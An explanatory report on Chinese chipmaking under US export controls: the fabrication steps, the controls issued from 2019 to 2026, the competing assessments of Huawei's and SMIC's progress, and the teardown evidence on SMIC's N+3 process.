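# China's chipmaking under US export controls: advanced fabrication, research and dependence on imported AI chips

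## How advanced chips are made and what the United States restricts

A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan dominate the production of the advanced chips that modern artificial intelligence runs on. Since October 2022 the United States has used that position to keep the most capable chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Chinese leaders had already wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, and the controls gave Chinese companies a pressing reason to build one. The two main firms in this effort are Huawei, which designs chips for phones, servers and AI, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

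### From design software to finished chip

AI accelerators are the data-centre chips that train and run AI models. To design one, engineers at Nvidia or Huawei write code that describes what the circuit should do. Design programs turn this description into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and check that signals will arrive on time and that a factory can print the result. The layout then goes onto a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

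The factory builds chips layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist. An etching machine then cuts that pattern into the film, usually with electrically charged gas. Inspection machines check for faults and confirm that the new layer lines up with the one beneath. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times over several months.

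The fineness of the pattern a scanner can print depends largely on the wavelength of its light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The better DUV scanners, called immersion scanners, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nm. They can print lines in one exposure that a DUV scanner needs extra exposures or process steps to print, a technique called multi-patterning. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV scanners, and it has never sold one to China.

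Manufacturers name each generation of their process, or process node, after a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number once described a part of the transistor but no longer measures anything on the chip. SMIC has dropped it for its newer processes, which it calls N+1, N+2 and N+3. ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) summarises an interview in which Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, argued that the name hardly matters if the chip reaches the speed and efficiency its buyer needs. The argument suits SMIC, but he is right about the labels. Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, is a better basis for comparing companies' processes.

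Each wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, and each copy is called a die. A die can measure at most about 850 mm². According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the two computing dies in Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, measure roughly 400 mm² each. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of that size. The share of dies that work is called the yield. A wafer costs the same to process however many of its dies work, so each working die costs three times as much when 40 work as when 120 do. Large dies tend to have lower yields because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect.

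Testers probe the dies before the factory saws the wafer apart. AI accelerators combine the good logic dies, which do the computing, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A packaging plant sets the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Thousands of short wires then carry data between them far faster than a circuit board could. Packaging also gets around the limit on die size. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. One failure at this stage can waste every good die in the package. After a last round of tests, the chip is ready for a server.

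At nearly every step the leader is a foreign firm with a smaller Chinese counterpart.

| Step | Leading firm | Main Chinese firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | Empyrean |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE |
| Etching | Lam Research (US) | AMEC |
| Deposition | Applied Materials (US) | Naura |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | Skyverse |
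| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| Test machines | Advantest (Japan) | Changchuan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET |

### Controls on companies, 2019 and 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It can put a company on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send that company goods covered by US export rules. It can also require a licence to send a type of product to an entire country. Under its foreign direct product rules, it can claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. Almost every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, so these rules can apply to much of the world's chip production.

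Huawei was the first large target. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect on 16 May 2019 and covered Huawei and 68 affiliates, including its chip design unit, HiSilicon. Suppliers now needed a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and the Bureau would refuse applications by default. The Bureau cited a New York indictment that accused Huawei of supplying American goods and banking services to Iran without permission, and of obstructing the officials who enforce the sanctions. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) said the listing was also meant to stop foreign-owned companies from using American technology against US security or foreign policy interests. A temporary licence, which lawyers described on JD Supra, allowed limited trade to continue. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, could also keep making Huawei's most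 advanced chips, which was a much bigger gap in the restrictions.

In 2020 the Bureau closed that gap, which officials described as a way around Huawei's 2019 listing. In May it claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools, and in August it extended the claim to chips that Huawei bought from other designers. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after May and stopped shipping in September. Huawei kept the chips it had already stockpiled, and the Bureau still licensed some sales of less advanced chips, such as Qualcomm's 4G phone chips.

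In December 2020 the Bureau added SMIC to the Entity List, citing its ties to China's military industry. The Bureau would normally deny licenses for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, and would review all other items case by case. EUV equipment plainly met the "uniquely required" test. Most other machines did not, because the same DUV scanner can print 28 nm chips for cars and 7 nm chips for phones, so SMIC could keep buying much of what it needed.

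### Controls on the whole country, 2022 to 2024

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. They covered high-performance computing chips, computers containing them, and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers or certain chip factories, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help those factories make advanced chips, defined as logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below and the denser kinds of memory.

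Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described the purpose as restricting China's military modernisation and its ability to violate human rights. The Bureau's reason for including machines was simple: a country that can make the restricted chips at home has no need to import them. Factories making older chips could still buy equipment. So could advanced ones, from ASML or from Tokyo Electron in Japan, wherever the American rules did not reach and those companies' own governments had no objection. (The rules on which Nvidia chips may go to China have changed several times since, and belong with the evidence on imports.)

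In July 2023, Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and above. The United States tightened its own rules in October. The equipment rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), which took effect in November, added more machines, and commentators on Mondaq saw the additions as an attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese lists. A companion rule changed the performance limits for chips and extended licensing to about 43 countries through which China might obtain them. The Bureau said the two rules were meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. The 2023 rules still did not restrict HBM sold separately, and ASML could keep selling its older immersion scanners to Chinese factories that made older chips.

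The December 2024 package restricted both memory chips and chipmaking equipment. It put controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls*. The stated aim was to further impair China's capacity to make chips for advanced weapons and AI. The package also added 140 entities, most of them in China, to the Entity List, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). China responded by banning, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

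The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by bandwidth density, which is the number of gigabytes a stack can move each second divided by its area. Anything above 2 GB per second per square millimetre needs a licence to be shipped to China, and every HBM stack then in production was above that limit. The Bureau said that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, and that cutting off the memory would slow China's attempt to make such chips at home. The memory rule applies only to HBM shipped on its own. Once a manufacturer has packaged it with a processor, only the rules for the finished chip apply, so HBM could still reach China inside a processor too weak to need a licence.

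The Bureau extended its controls on equipment made abroad. Chinese companies had kept buying foreign tools that depended on American technology, often only because of the chips inside them. Exporters must now treat even a single chip in a listed type of machine as a warning sign that US rules apply. A physical connection between a plant that makes older chips and one that makes advanced chips is another warning sign, and the supplier must treat both plants as advanced unless it can show otherwise.

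The new foreign-product rules largely exempt exporters in allied countries that can run their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. A licence exception also lets certain restricted factories buy equipment for older chips, provided they don't use it to make advanced ones and the suppliers report each installation. Only one company qualified at first.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

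ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from June 2026, found no substantive update to the equipment rules since December 2024. It identified maintenance as the largest remaining gap. American toolmakers such as KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even when they could no longer sell the same machine there. Scanners need constant upkeep and spare parts, so this servicing helps keep existing production lines running.

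New rules have dealt instead with chips that foreign factories make for Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 gives them fewer ways to show this, and also restricts data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the rule's main changes, none of which concerns chipmaking machines. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, in practice, a foundry needs a licence for advanced chips from any designer without approved or authorised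 status, wherever the chips are going.

Congress may further restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House and Senate in April 2026, would bar sales of immersion DUV scanners to every factory in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that it would also name five companies in law (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) and by default refuse them new tools, spare parts and servicing. Its sponsors want to stop these companies from buying machines for older plants and moving them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls before Washington imposed its own on their companies.

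The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by June. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reported that it was still a proposal in late November and that the Dutch government was resisting it.

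### Three questions that people confuse

A good deal of the argument about Chinese chips comes from people answering one question with evidence that belongs to another.

If a laboratory takes apart a phone, finds a chip from SMIC and measures its transistors, that single chip is enough to show that China can make chips of that density, whatever the cost.

A single specimen is almost no help in judging whether China can make many advanced chips at a bearable cost. That depends on yield, on how many wafers a factory can process in a month, and on the supply of memory and packaging. Companies rarely publish their yields, so most figures are estimates. Xie conceded that multi-patterning lengthens production and raises costs significantly, which he thinks makes it better suited to specialised batches than to high-volume consumer goods.

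China's AI chip production still depends on foreign parts and machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. It cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip that year, that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The dies that SMIC makes also depend on foreign equipment, because its 7 nm lines use scanners from ASML and Nikon. The Chinese company SMEE has built a scanner, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any factory uses it in production.

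Each control also affects Chinese chipmaking differently. SMIC reached 7 nm without EUV scanners, but lacking them made every wafer slower and more expensive to process. The HBM rule limits how many finished accelerators China can ship, but not its ability to make logic dies. A ban on servicing would disrupt factories that are already running, and the severity would depend on how well Chinese engineers can maintain ASML's scanners without the company's help.

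## Four views of how far China has come

Analysts, chip executives and officials disagree widely about how far China has come. Most hold one of four views. Each view has supporters who know the industry well, many of whom stand to gain if others believe them.

### The gap is wide, and the controls keep it wide

American supporters of the controls compare Chinese chips with Nvidia's. They focus on the total computing power a company can produce each year, which is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Huawei is behind on both, so its gap in total computing power is larger than its gap in either one. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and estimates Huawei's total computing power for 2026 at under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

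Epoch AI gives several reasons to expect the gap to last. SMIC has little room to shrink its transistors without EUV scanners, and China probably won't make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Chinese memory makers have only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Nvidia is also building larger packages and plans to stack its dies, and it starts from transistors about twice as dense as any SMIC can make. Huawei could therefore deliver everything on its published roadmap and still be behind at the end of the decade. Epoch AI says the controls have made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei, but doesn't claim they have stopped it.

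Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) drew a firmer conclusion in CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). A week earlier, the Trump administration had announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious rival. McGuire argued instead that Huawei was "evidence that the controls are working". Huawei's own roadmap showed that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would have less processing power than the 910C it was then selling. To McGuire, this suggested that SMIC was struggling to match the chips Huawei had obtained from TSMC. He also thinks computing hardware is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear lead, since China matches or beats it in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If he is right, selling China good chips would give away that lead.

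David Feith's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek talk openly about a shortage of advanced chips, that the Chinese government complains about the controls, and that brokers go to great lengths to smuggle in banned chips. "Those are not signs of a policy that has failed," Feith said. He thinks the controls on chipmaking machines may matter even more than those on chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that China already has the motive to close the gap, and that selling it chips or machines would give it the means.

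Some people who do not think China is behind in AI generally also hold this view. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates eight layers of the AI industry. It rates semiconductors "G7+ dominant", meaning that the G7 countries and their partners are well ahead. But it rates China ahead in raw materials, energy and connected devices, and the two sides level in AI models.

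Some of these people are defending policies they worked on. McGuire was a technology official on the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Brookings quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calling the decision to loosen the chip controls "nuts." Feith was urging the Senate to pass six bills, including the MATCH Act. Epoch AI has no comparable stake, and its study ends with a forecast rather than a recommendation.

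These sources are also less independent than they look. Feith took his comparison of Nvidia's and Huawei's chips from McGuire and his production estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Saif Khan, who co-wrote those estimates, also gave Epoch AI feedback on its study. McGuire and Epoch AI both rely heavily on Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps.

### China is replacing foreign chips and will not go back

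Chinese industry figures and state media prefer to compare China with its own recent past. In November 2026 SMIC reported record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, about 90% of it from Chinese customers. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry institute in Beijing, discussed the results with Global Times, a newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group. He called the move to Chinese chips "an unstoppable trend", whether Washington tightens or eases its controls. He thinks the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide" and expects much bigger breakthroughs within three years.

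In Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026), also in Global Times, Xiang based his case on China's advances along the whole supply chain, in equipment, design, fabrication, packaging and materials. He said that no single breakthrough explained its progress. Several companies had also made recent announcements. CXMT had begun mass production of a new generation of DRAM, and Huawei had brought forward its next Ascend chip by nine months. MetaX, a smaller designer of AI chips, said it was producing a chip on an entirely domestic process.

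An unsigned Global Times commentary argued that this progress should continue. The AI boom brings Chinese chipmakers more customers, whose spending funds research into better chips, which attract still more customers. Chinese technology companies are also adapting their AI models to run on Chinese processors, which makes further purchases of those processors easier.

The argument is older than the 2022 controls. In China Electronics News' *积极理性应对全球半导体产业变局* (2021), Ye Tianchun, a vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that foreign governments could still put the industry on the defensive but could no longer "choke it to death". Ten years earlier, he said, the industry had been close to a state of shock. By 2021 it had a fairly complete supply chain with some pieces missing, which he credited to three successive five-year plans. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling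 by the United States*, Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, explained how American pressure could help fill in the missing pieces. China needs its chip companies to buy from and sell to one another, and Lu expected the controls to make that choice easier for them.

Jensen Huang made an American version of this argument when he led Nvidia. Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* reported that he called the controls a failure in May 2025. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. Huang said the ban had pushed Chinese companies towards Chinese suppliers and prompted Beijing to invest aggressively in a supply chain free of foreign companies. Later that year he described China as "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. He still held this view of the controls in the autumn of 2026.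 "I think we made a mistake, and this mistake is hard to unwind," he said in an interview quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, thinks the controls also hurt American companies directly. ITIF (2025) argued that chipmakers need worldwide sales to pay for each new generation of products because the American market alone is too small. If so, every sale Nvidia loses in China leaves it with less to invest, and a Chinese competitor may gain the customer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, only partly because of leaky enforcement.

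The parties to this debate have large interests at stake. The Chinese government would like Washington to believe that the controls are futile, and Global Times is a Party newspaper. Ye was speaking for an industry that depends on state support. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Observer also credits Huang's lobbying with helping Nvidia regain access to the Chinese market in 2025. He resigned in November 2026, leaving this side of the American debate without its most influential business leader.

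### The whole system matters more than the process node

Huawei's engineers instead propose working around the gap in transistor density. He Tingbo, the president of Huawei's semiconductor business, set out the plan on 25 May 2026 in a keynote at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS), an academic conference. The keynote was titled "New Semiconductor Path in Practice", according to Reuters' *Huawei proposes new path for chip development amid US sanctions* (2026). She called the plan's central idea the Tau Scaling Law, in which the Greek letter tau stands for the time a system spends moving and processing data.

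For decades, chipmakers improved their products mainly by shrinking transistors. Huawei's He Tingbo proposes cutting the time signals spend travelling, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, and on a flat die some signals have to cross long wires. Huawei's method, called LogicFolding, splits the circuit between two dies and bonds one on top of the other, so some of those signals can take a short vertical connection instead. Stacking also fits more transistors above each square millimetre of the chip's footprint, and Huawei expects it to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

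The same reasoning applies to a whole data centre. Companies train large AI models on thousands of processors, and each processor sits idle while it waits for data from the others. Faster connections and better software can get more work out of the same chips. Huawei therefore plans to join thousands of Ascend chips in a single scale-up domain, whereas Nvidia's current racks join 72. *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026), by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, calls this a "different game, different rules" approach.

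SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng reaches a similar conclusion from the manufacturing side. According to ChinaTechNews's summary of his interview, he put the performance of Chinese logic chips at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels. He also pointed out that some commercial processors from 5 nm and 4 nm lines had heat and efficiency problems, so a more advanced node doesn't guarantee a better product.

Wang Ping, of the Chinese toolmaker CETC Electronics Equipment, argued in China Electronics News' *AI重塑半导体技术演进与产业格局* (2025) that packaging could make up for China's lag in process technology. Designers can combine several small dies, or chiplets, in one package and get advanced performance from mature processes. Wang argued that chiplets are also cheaper and quicker to develop. But Wang said that Chinese chiplet packaging was still exploratory, and that foreign suppliers mostly offered standard machines that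 did not suit Chinese customers' processes.

Huawei needs customers to believe in this approach years before the products exist. A company that builds its data centres around Ascend chips must also adapt its software to them, and it will hesitate if it expects Huawei to fall behind. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised in September 2025 to double performance almost every year, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap*. He called computing power "the most critical element" for China. The other advocates have interests too, since Xie helped found the company whose processes he defends, and Wang's employer develops the thinning and bonding machines that advanced packaging requires.

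### The deeper weakness is in basic research

Scientists and officials who write for Chinese readers are often more critical of Chinese chipmaking than Global Times is. Many of them think China lacks machines and materials because it does too little original science or because its laboratories and factories are poorly connected.

Chinese commentators usually describe foreign control of a vital technology as a hand around the neck. In March 2025, the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) warned that the grip was moving from the neck to the brain, meaning that countries now compete over the scientific ideas from which technologies come. Semiconductors grew out of quantum mechanics, and the magazine argued that only a country that leads in basic research can control its key technologies. A country that learns to copy current machines may still need permission to buy the next generation. Ye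 had similarly argued in 2021 that a company can close a gap in the supply chain, but that the gap will reopen if the company fails to keep up with the technology.

The *Bulletin*, a policy journal published by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has covered this subject several times. In *Strengthen Building of Basic Reach Capacity for Semiconductor Research*, Luo and Li (2023) presented stronger basic research as a "beacon" on the way to self-reliance. In *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) told Chinese toolmakers to move from "catch-up substitution" to "path innovation". Substitution means building a Chinese version of a machine that a foreign company already sells. Ye and colleagues want the industry to explore new technical routes as well, so that it depends less on a technology system defined by others. Their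 examples are 3D integration and gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides.

Other scientists worry more about the link to industry. In December 2025, several members of China's two national academies advised on the 2026–2030 plan in China Electronics News' *电子信息产业“十五五”发展院士谈* (2025). Wu Hanming, a chip engineer, said pilot production lines had removed a bottleneck between design and manufacturing. He now wants universities to set up a joint centre for research that many chip companies could use. Ouyang Zhongcan, who works on displays, asked for better ways to judge and reward researchers who turn results into products. Chen Xiaohong said Chinese AI was still weak in original innovation and high-end chips.

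In *Key technological challenges and collaborative innovation pathways of China's integrated circuits* (2025), Xiong, Zhan and colleagues blame domestic shortcomings as well as outside pressure. They find bottlenecks in design, manufacturing, design software and packaging.

The Party leadership shares at least part of this diagnosis. In October 2025 its Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to make decisive breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. It also encouraged companies to spend more on basic research and to lead joint projects with other institutions. In *“十五五”开新篇章，半导体迎战略新机遇* (2025), China Galaxy Securities quotes the text at length and reads it as a promise of support for the whole chip supply chain, including equipment, materials and design tools.

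Scientists who call research weak are usually also asking for more research funding, and Wu was proposing a new research centre. Officials can use the same claim to justify a larger role for the state. China Galaxy is a stockbroker, and its clients may want to buy shares in the toolmakers that the policy favours. Still, none of them gains much by understating what Chinese factories can already do, because the case for more funding also depends on showing that past funding worked.

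### Where the views agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different comparisons. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia in the same year, while Xiang compares Chinese chipmakers with what they could do in 2021. SMIC can have record sales and Huawei nearly double its output of Ascend chips while Nvidia pulls further ahead of both.

He Tingbo and Epoch AI also start from the same limit, since Huawei would have less need to stack 5 nm-class dies if SMIC could print much finer transistors. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems. Even in Ma's upbeat article, Liu Gang, the chief economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that China still lagged in advanced manufacturing and that a clever chip architecture is not enough "if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up". Ye holds two of the four views. He thinks that foreign governments can no longer kill the industry,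 and also that it cannot survive on substitution.

Few people on any side expect the controls to stop China permanently. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which supports the controls, concludes that they can at best "slow and disrupt" Huawei and SMIC. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes them, says the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to "for how long".

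Surprisingly, Xiang and Feith both believe that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the US did. Huang's case for selling to China depends on this being at least partly wrong, because it assumes that Chinese buyers would have switched to domestic chips more slowly if they had had access to Nvidia's.

### The questions in dispute

What remains is a set of disagreements about facts:

1. How advanced is SMIC's best process? Xie speaks of 5 nm performance, while McGuire wrote in December 2025 that SMIC was stuck at 7 nm.
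2. Can Chinese companies replace foreign chipmaking machines and design software? SMEE now says that several of its scanners have worked for long periods on Chinese production lines. Printing the finest layers of an advanced chip is a harder test.
3. Is Chinese research weak, or does good research fail to reach the factory? More money for laboratories would help with the first problem but might do little for the second.
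4. Does success in phones carry over to servers and AI accelerators? Huawei is trying LogicFolding on its Kirin phone chips first, and an Ascend chip is far larger and hotter.
5. How many AI chips can China make? Chinese companies announce new processors every few months, but Epoch AI thinks that a shortage of HBM will hold down production for several years.
6. Can larger systems, better software and stacked dies make up for weaker chips? He Tingbo is betting that they can. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to use the same methods with better transistors.
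7. How far does Chinese AI depend on imported chips? Global Times describes an industry that needs American technology less and less. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's computing power through 2025.
8. Have the controls slowed China or hastened its independence? McGuire and Feith stress the delay, and Huang and ITIF the push towards Chinese suppliers. Both effects could be real, and then the dispute is over which is larger and how soon each one is felt.

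## How advanced SMIC's best process is

SMIC's best process in production is N+3, which Huawei has used in its top phones since November 2025. It packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a late version of TSMC's 7 nm generation, and less densely than commercial 5 nm processes. McGuire's claim that SMIC was stuck at 7 nm is therefore closer to the truth about the process itself than Xie's talk of 5 nm performance. But "stuck" is too strong, because SMIC has made real progress since 2023 without the EUV scanners that its leading competitors use for their finest layers.

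### Why fine lines are hard to print without EUV

Engineers describe a row of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from the edge of one line to the same edge of the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of one line. A standard formula in optics gives the finest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. It cannot exceed 1 in air, where the best DUV lenses reached about 0.93. Water bends light more than air does, so immersion scanners reach 1.35.

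The factor k1 covers everything else, including illumination angle, mask design and resist quality. Engineers can lower it, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure. Closely spaced lines on the mask split the light into several beams, and the lens must collect at least two of them to form an image. Below 0.25 it collects only one, so the wafer receives uniform light with no pattern.

For an immersion scanner, 193 nm divided by 1.35 is about 143 nm. At the theoretical limit of k1, that gives a half-pitch of 36 nm and a pitch of 72 nm. Factories need some margin for focus errors and uneven wafers, so they work nearer a k1 of 0.28, which gives a half-pitch of 40 nm and a pitch of 80 nm.

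An EUV scanner has a much smaller numerical aperture (0.33 in standard machines), but its wavelength is 14 times shorter. With the same k1, the minimum pitch is 23 nm. In practice, random variation in the number of photons that reach each spot keeps factories nearer 30 nm, still far finer than 80 nm.

### Double and quadruple patterning

The finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip have a pitch of about 40 nm, half of what an immersion scanner can print at once. Factories without EUV usually make up the difference with self-aligned double patterning:

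1. The scanner prints a row of temporary ridges, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. A deposition machine covers the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine strips the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it on the sides of the ridges.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, called spacers, so the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The factory uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer beneath.
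6. The scanner prints one or more further patterns to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, with the spacers now serving as mandrels. That halves the pitch again, to about 20 nm.

The method is called "self-aligned" because the thickness of the film, rather than the scanner's alignment, sets the spacing of the lines. Factories can also split a pattern between two masks and expose the wafer twice, but if the scanner places one mask 3 nm off, half the lines end up 3 nm out of place.

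Self-alignment doesn't help position the cuts. A cut has to sever one line and miss its neighbours, so it can stray by only about a quarter of the pitch, or 10 nm at a pitch of 40 nm and 8 nm at 32.5 nm. Errors in the size of the cut use up part of that margin. The gaps between lines can also alternate between wide and narrow if the ridges are slightly too wide or the film slightly too thick, and in quadruple patterning the errors of two rounds add up.

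Double patterning needs at least two masks for a layer that EUV could print with one. Quadruple patterning needs no extra mask for the lines, but it often needs extra masks for the cuts, because cuts too close together for the scanner to separate must go on different masks. Every additional exposure, film or etch takes time on an expensive machine and adds to the risk of ruining the wafer.

### SMIC's generations since the Kirin 9000S

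SMIC has not published a roadmap for its advanced processes, so teardowns of Huawei's phones are the best public record of them.

TSMC made Huawei's 2020 chip, the Kirin 9000, on its 5 nm process, N5. After TSMC stopped supplying it, Huawei used Qualcomm 4G chips in its flagship phones until 2023, when it released the Mate 60 Pro with a new chip, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* identified the new chip's process as N+2, SMIC's second 7 nm generation, and found that SMIC had made the chip without EUV.

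When SMIC made 7 nm chips with DUV, it used a method that others had already shown to work. TSMC's original 7 nm process also used DUV, and TSMC turned to EUV only with a later version, N7+. With N+3, SMIC has taken DUV further than TSMC did.

Huawei's next two flagship chips, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, still used N+2. N+3 first appeared in the Kirin 9030, which came out in the Mate 80 series in November 2025, a little over two years after the Mate 60 Pro.

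Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, its first chip with LogicFolding, appeared in a folding phone in September 2026 and in the most expensive Mate 90 models in October. Geekerwan, a technology video channel, had a laboratory slice one open. According to Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Geekerwan found two dies bonded together, one for computing made on N+3 and one for cache and connections made on N+2. In a second examination, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, the analysis firm Kurnal Insights photographed the dies, which measure about 121 mm² each. An online commentator who studied the photographs named the same two processes.

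Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this, and a commentator's reading of a photograph is weak evidence. Still, the identifications agree with each other and with what Huawei has said. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, told reporters before the Mate 90 launch that China's advanced chipmaking still relies on DUV machines, according to The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*. If the identifications are right, Huawei went a full year without a new process from SMIC and got its improvements from stacking.

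These are in commercial production. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023. Phone dies are small, though, so these shipments do not establish what yields are like on the much larger dies of AI accelerators.

### What the teardowns of the Kirin 9030 found

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, concluded from measurements of the Kirin 9030's structures that SMIC made the chip on N+3, a scaled-down development of its 7 nm process. N+3 was meaningfully denser than the earlier process but still "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Before anyone opened the chip, observers had guessed that it used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2.

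A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5 nm class. The two statements can both be true, since the first is about the size of the structures and the second is about performance, but quoted separately they suggest opposite conclusions about how advanced the process is.

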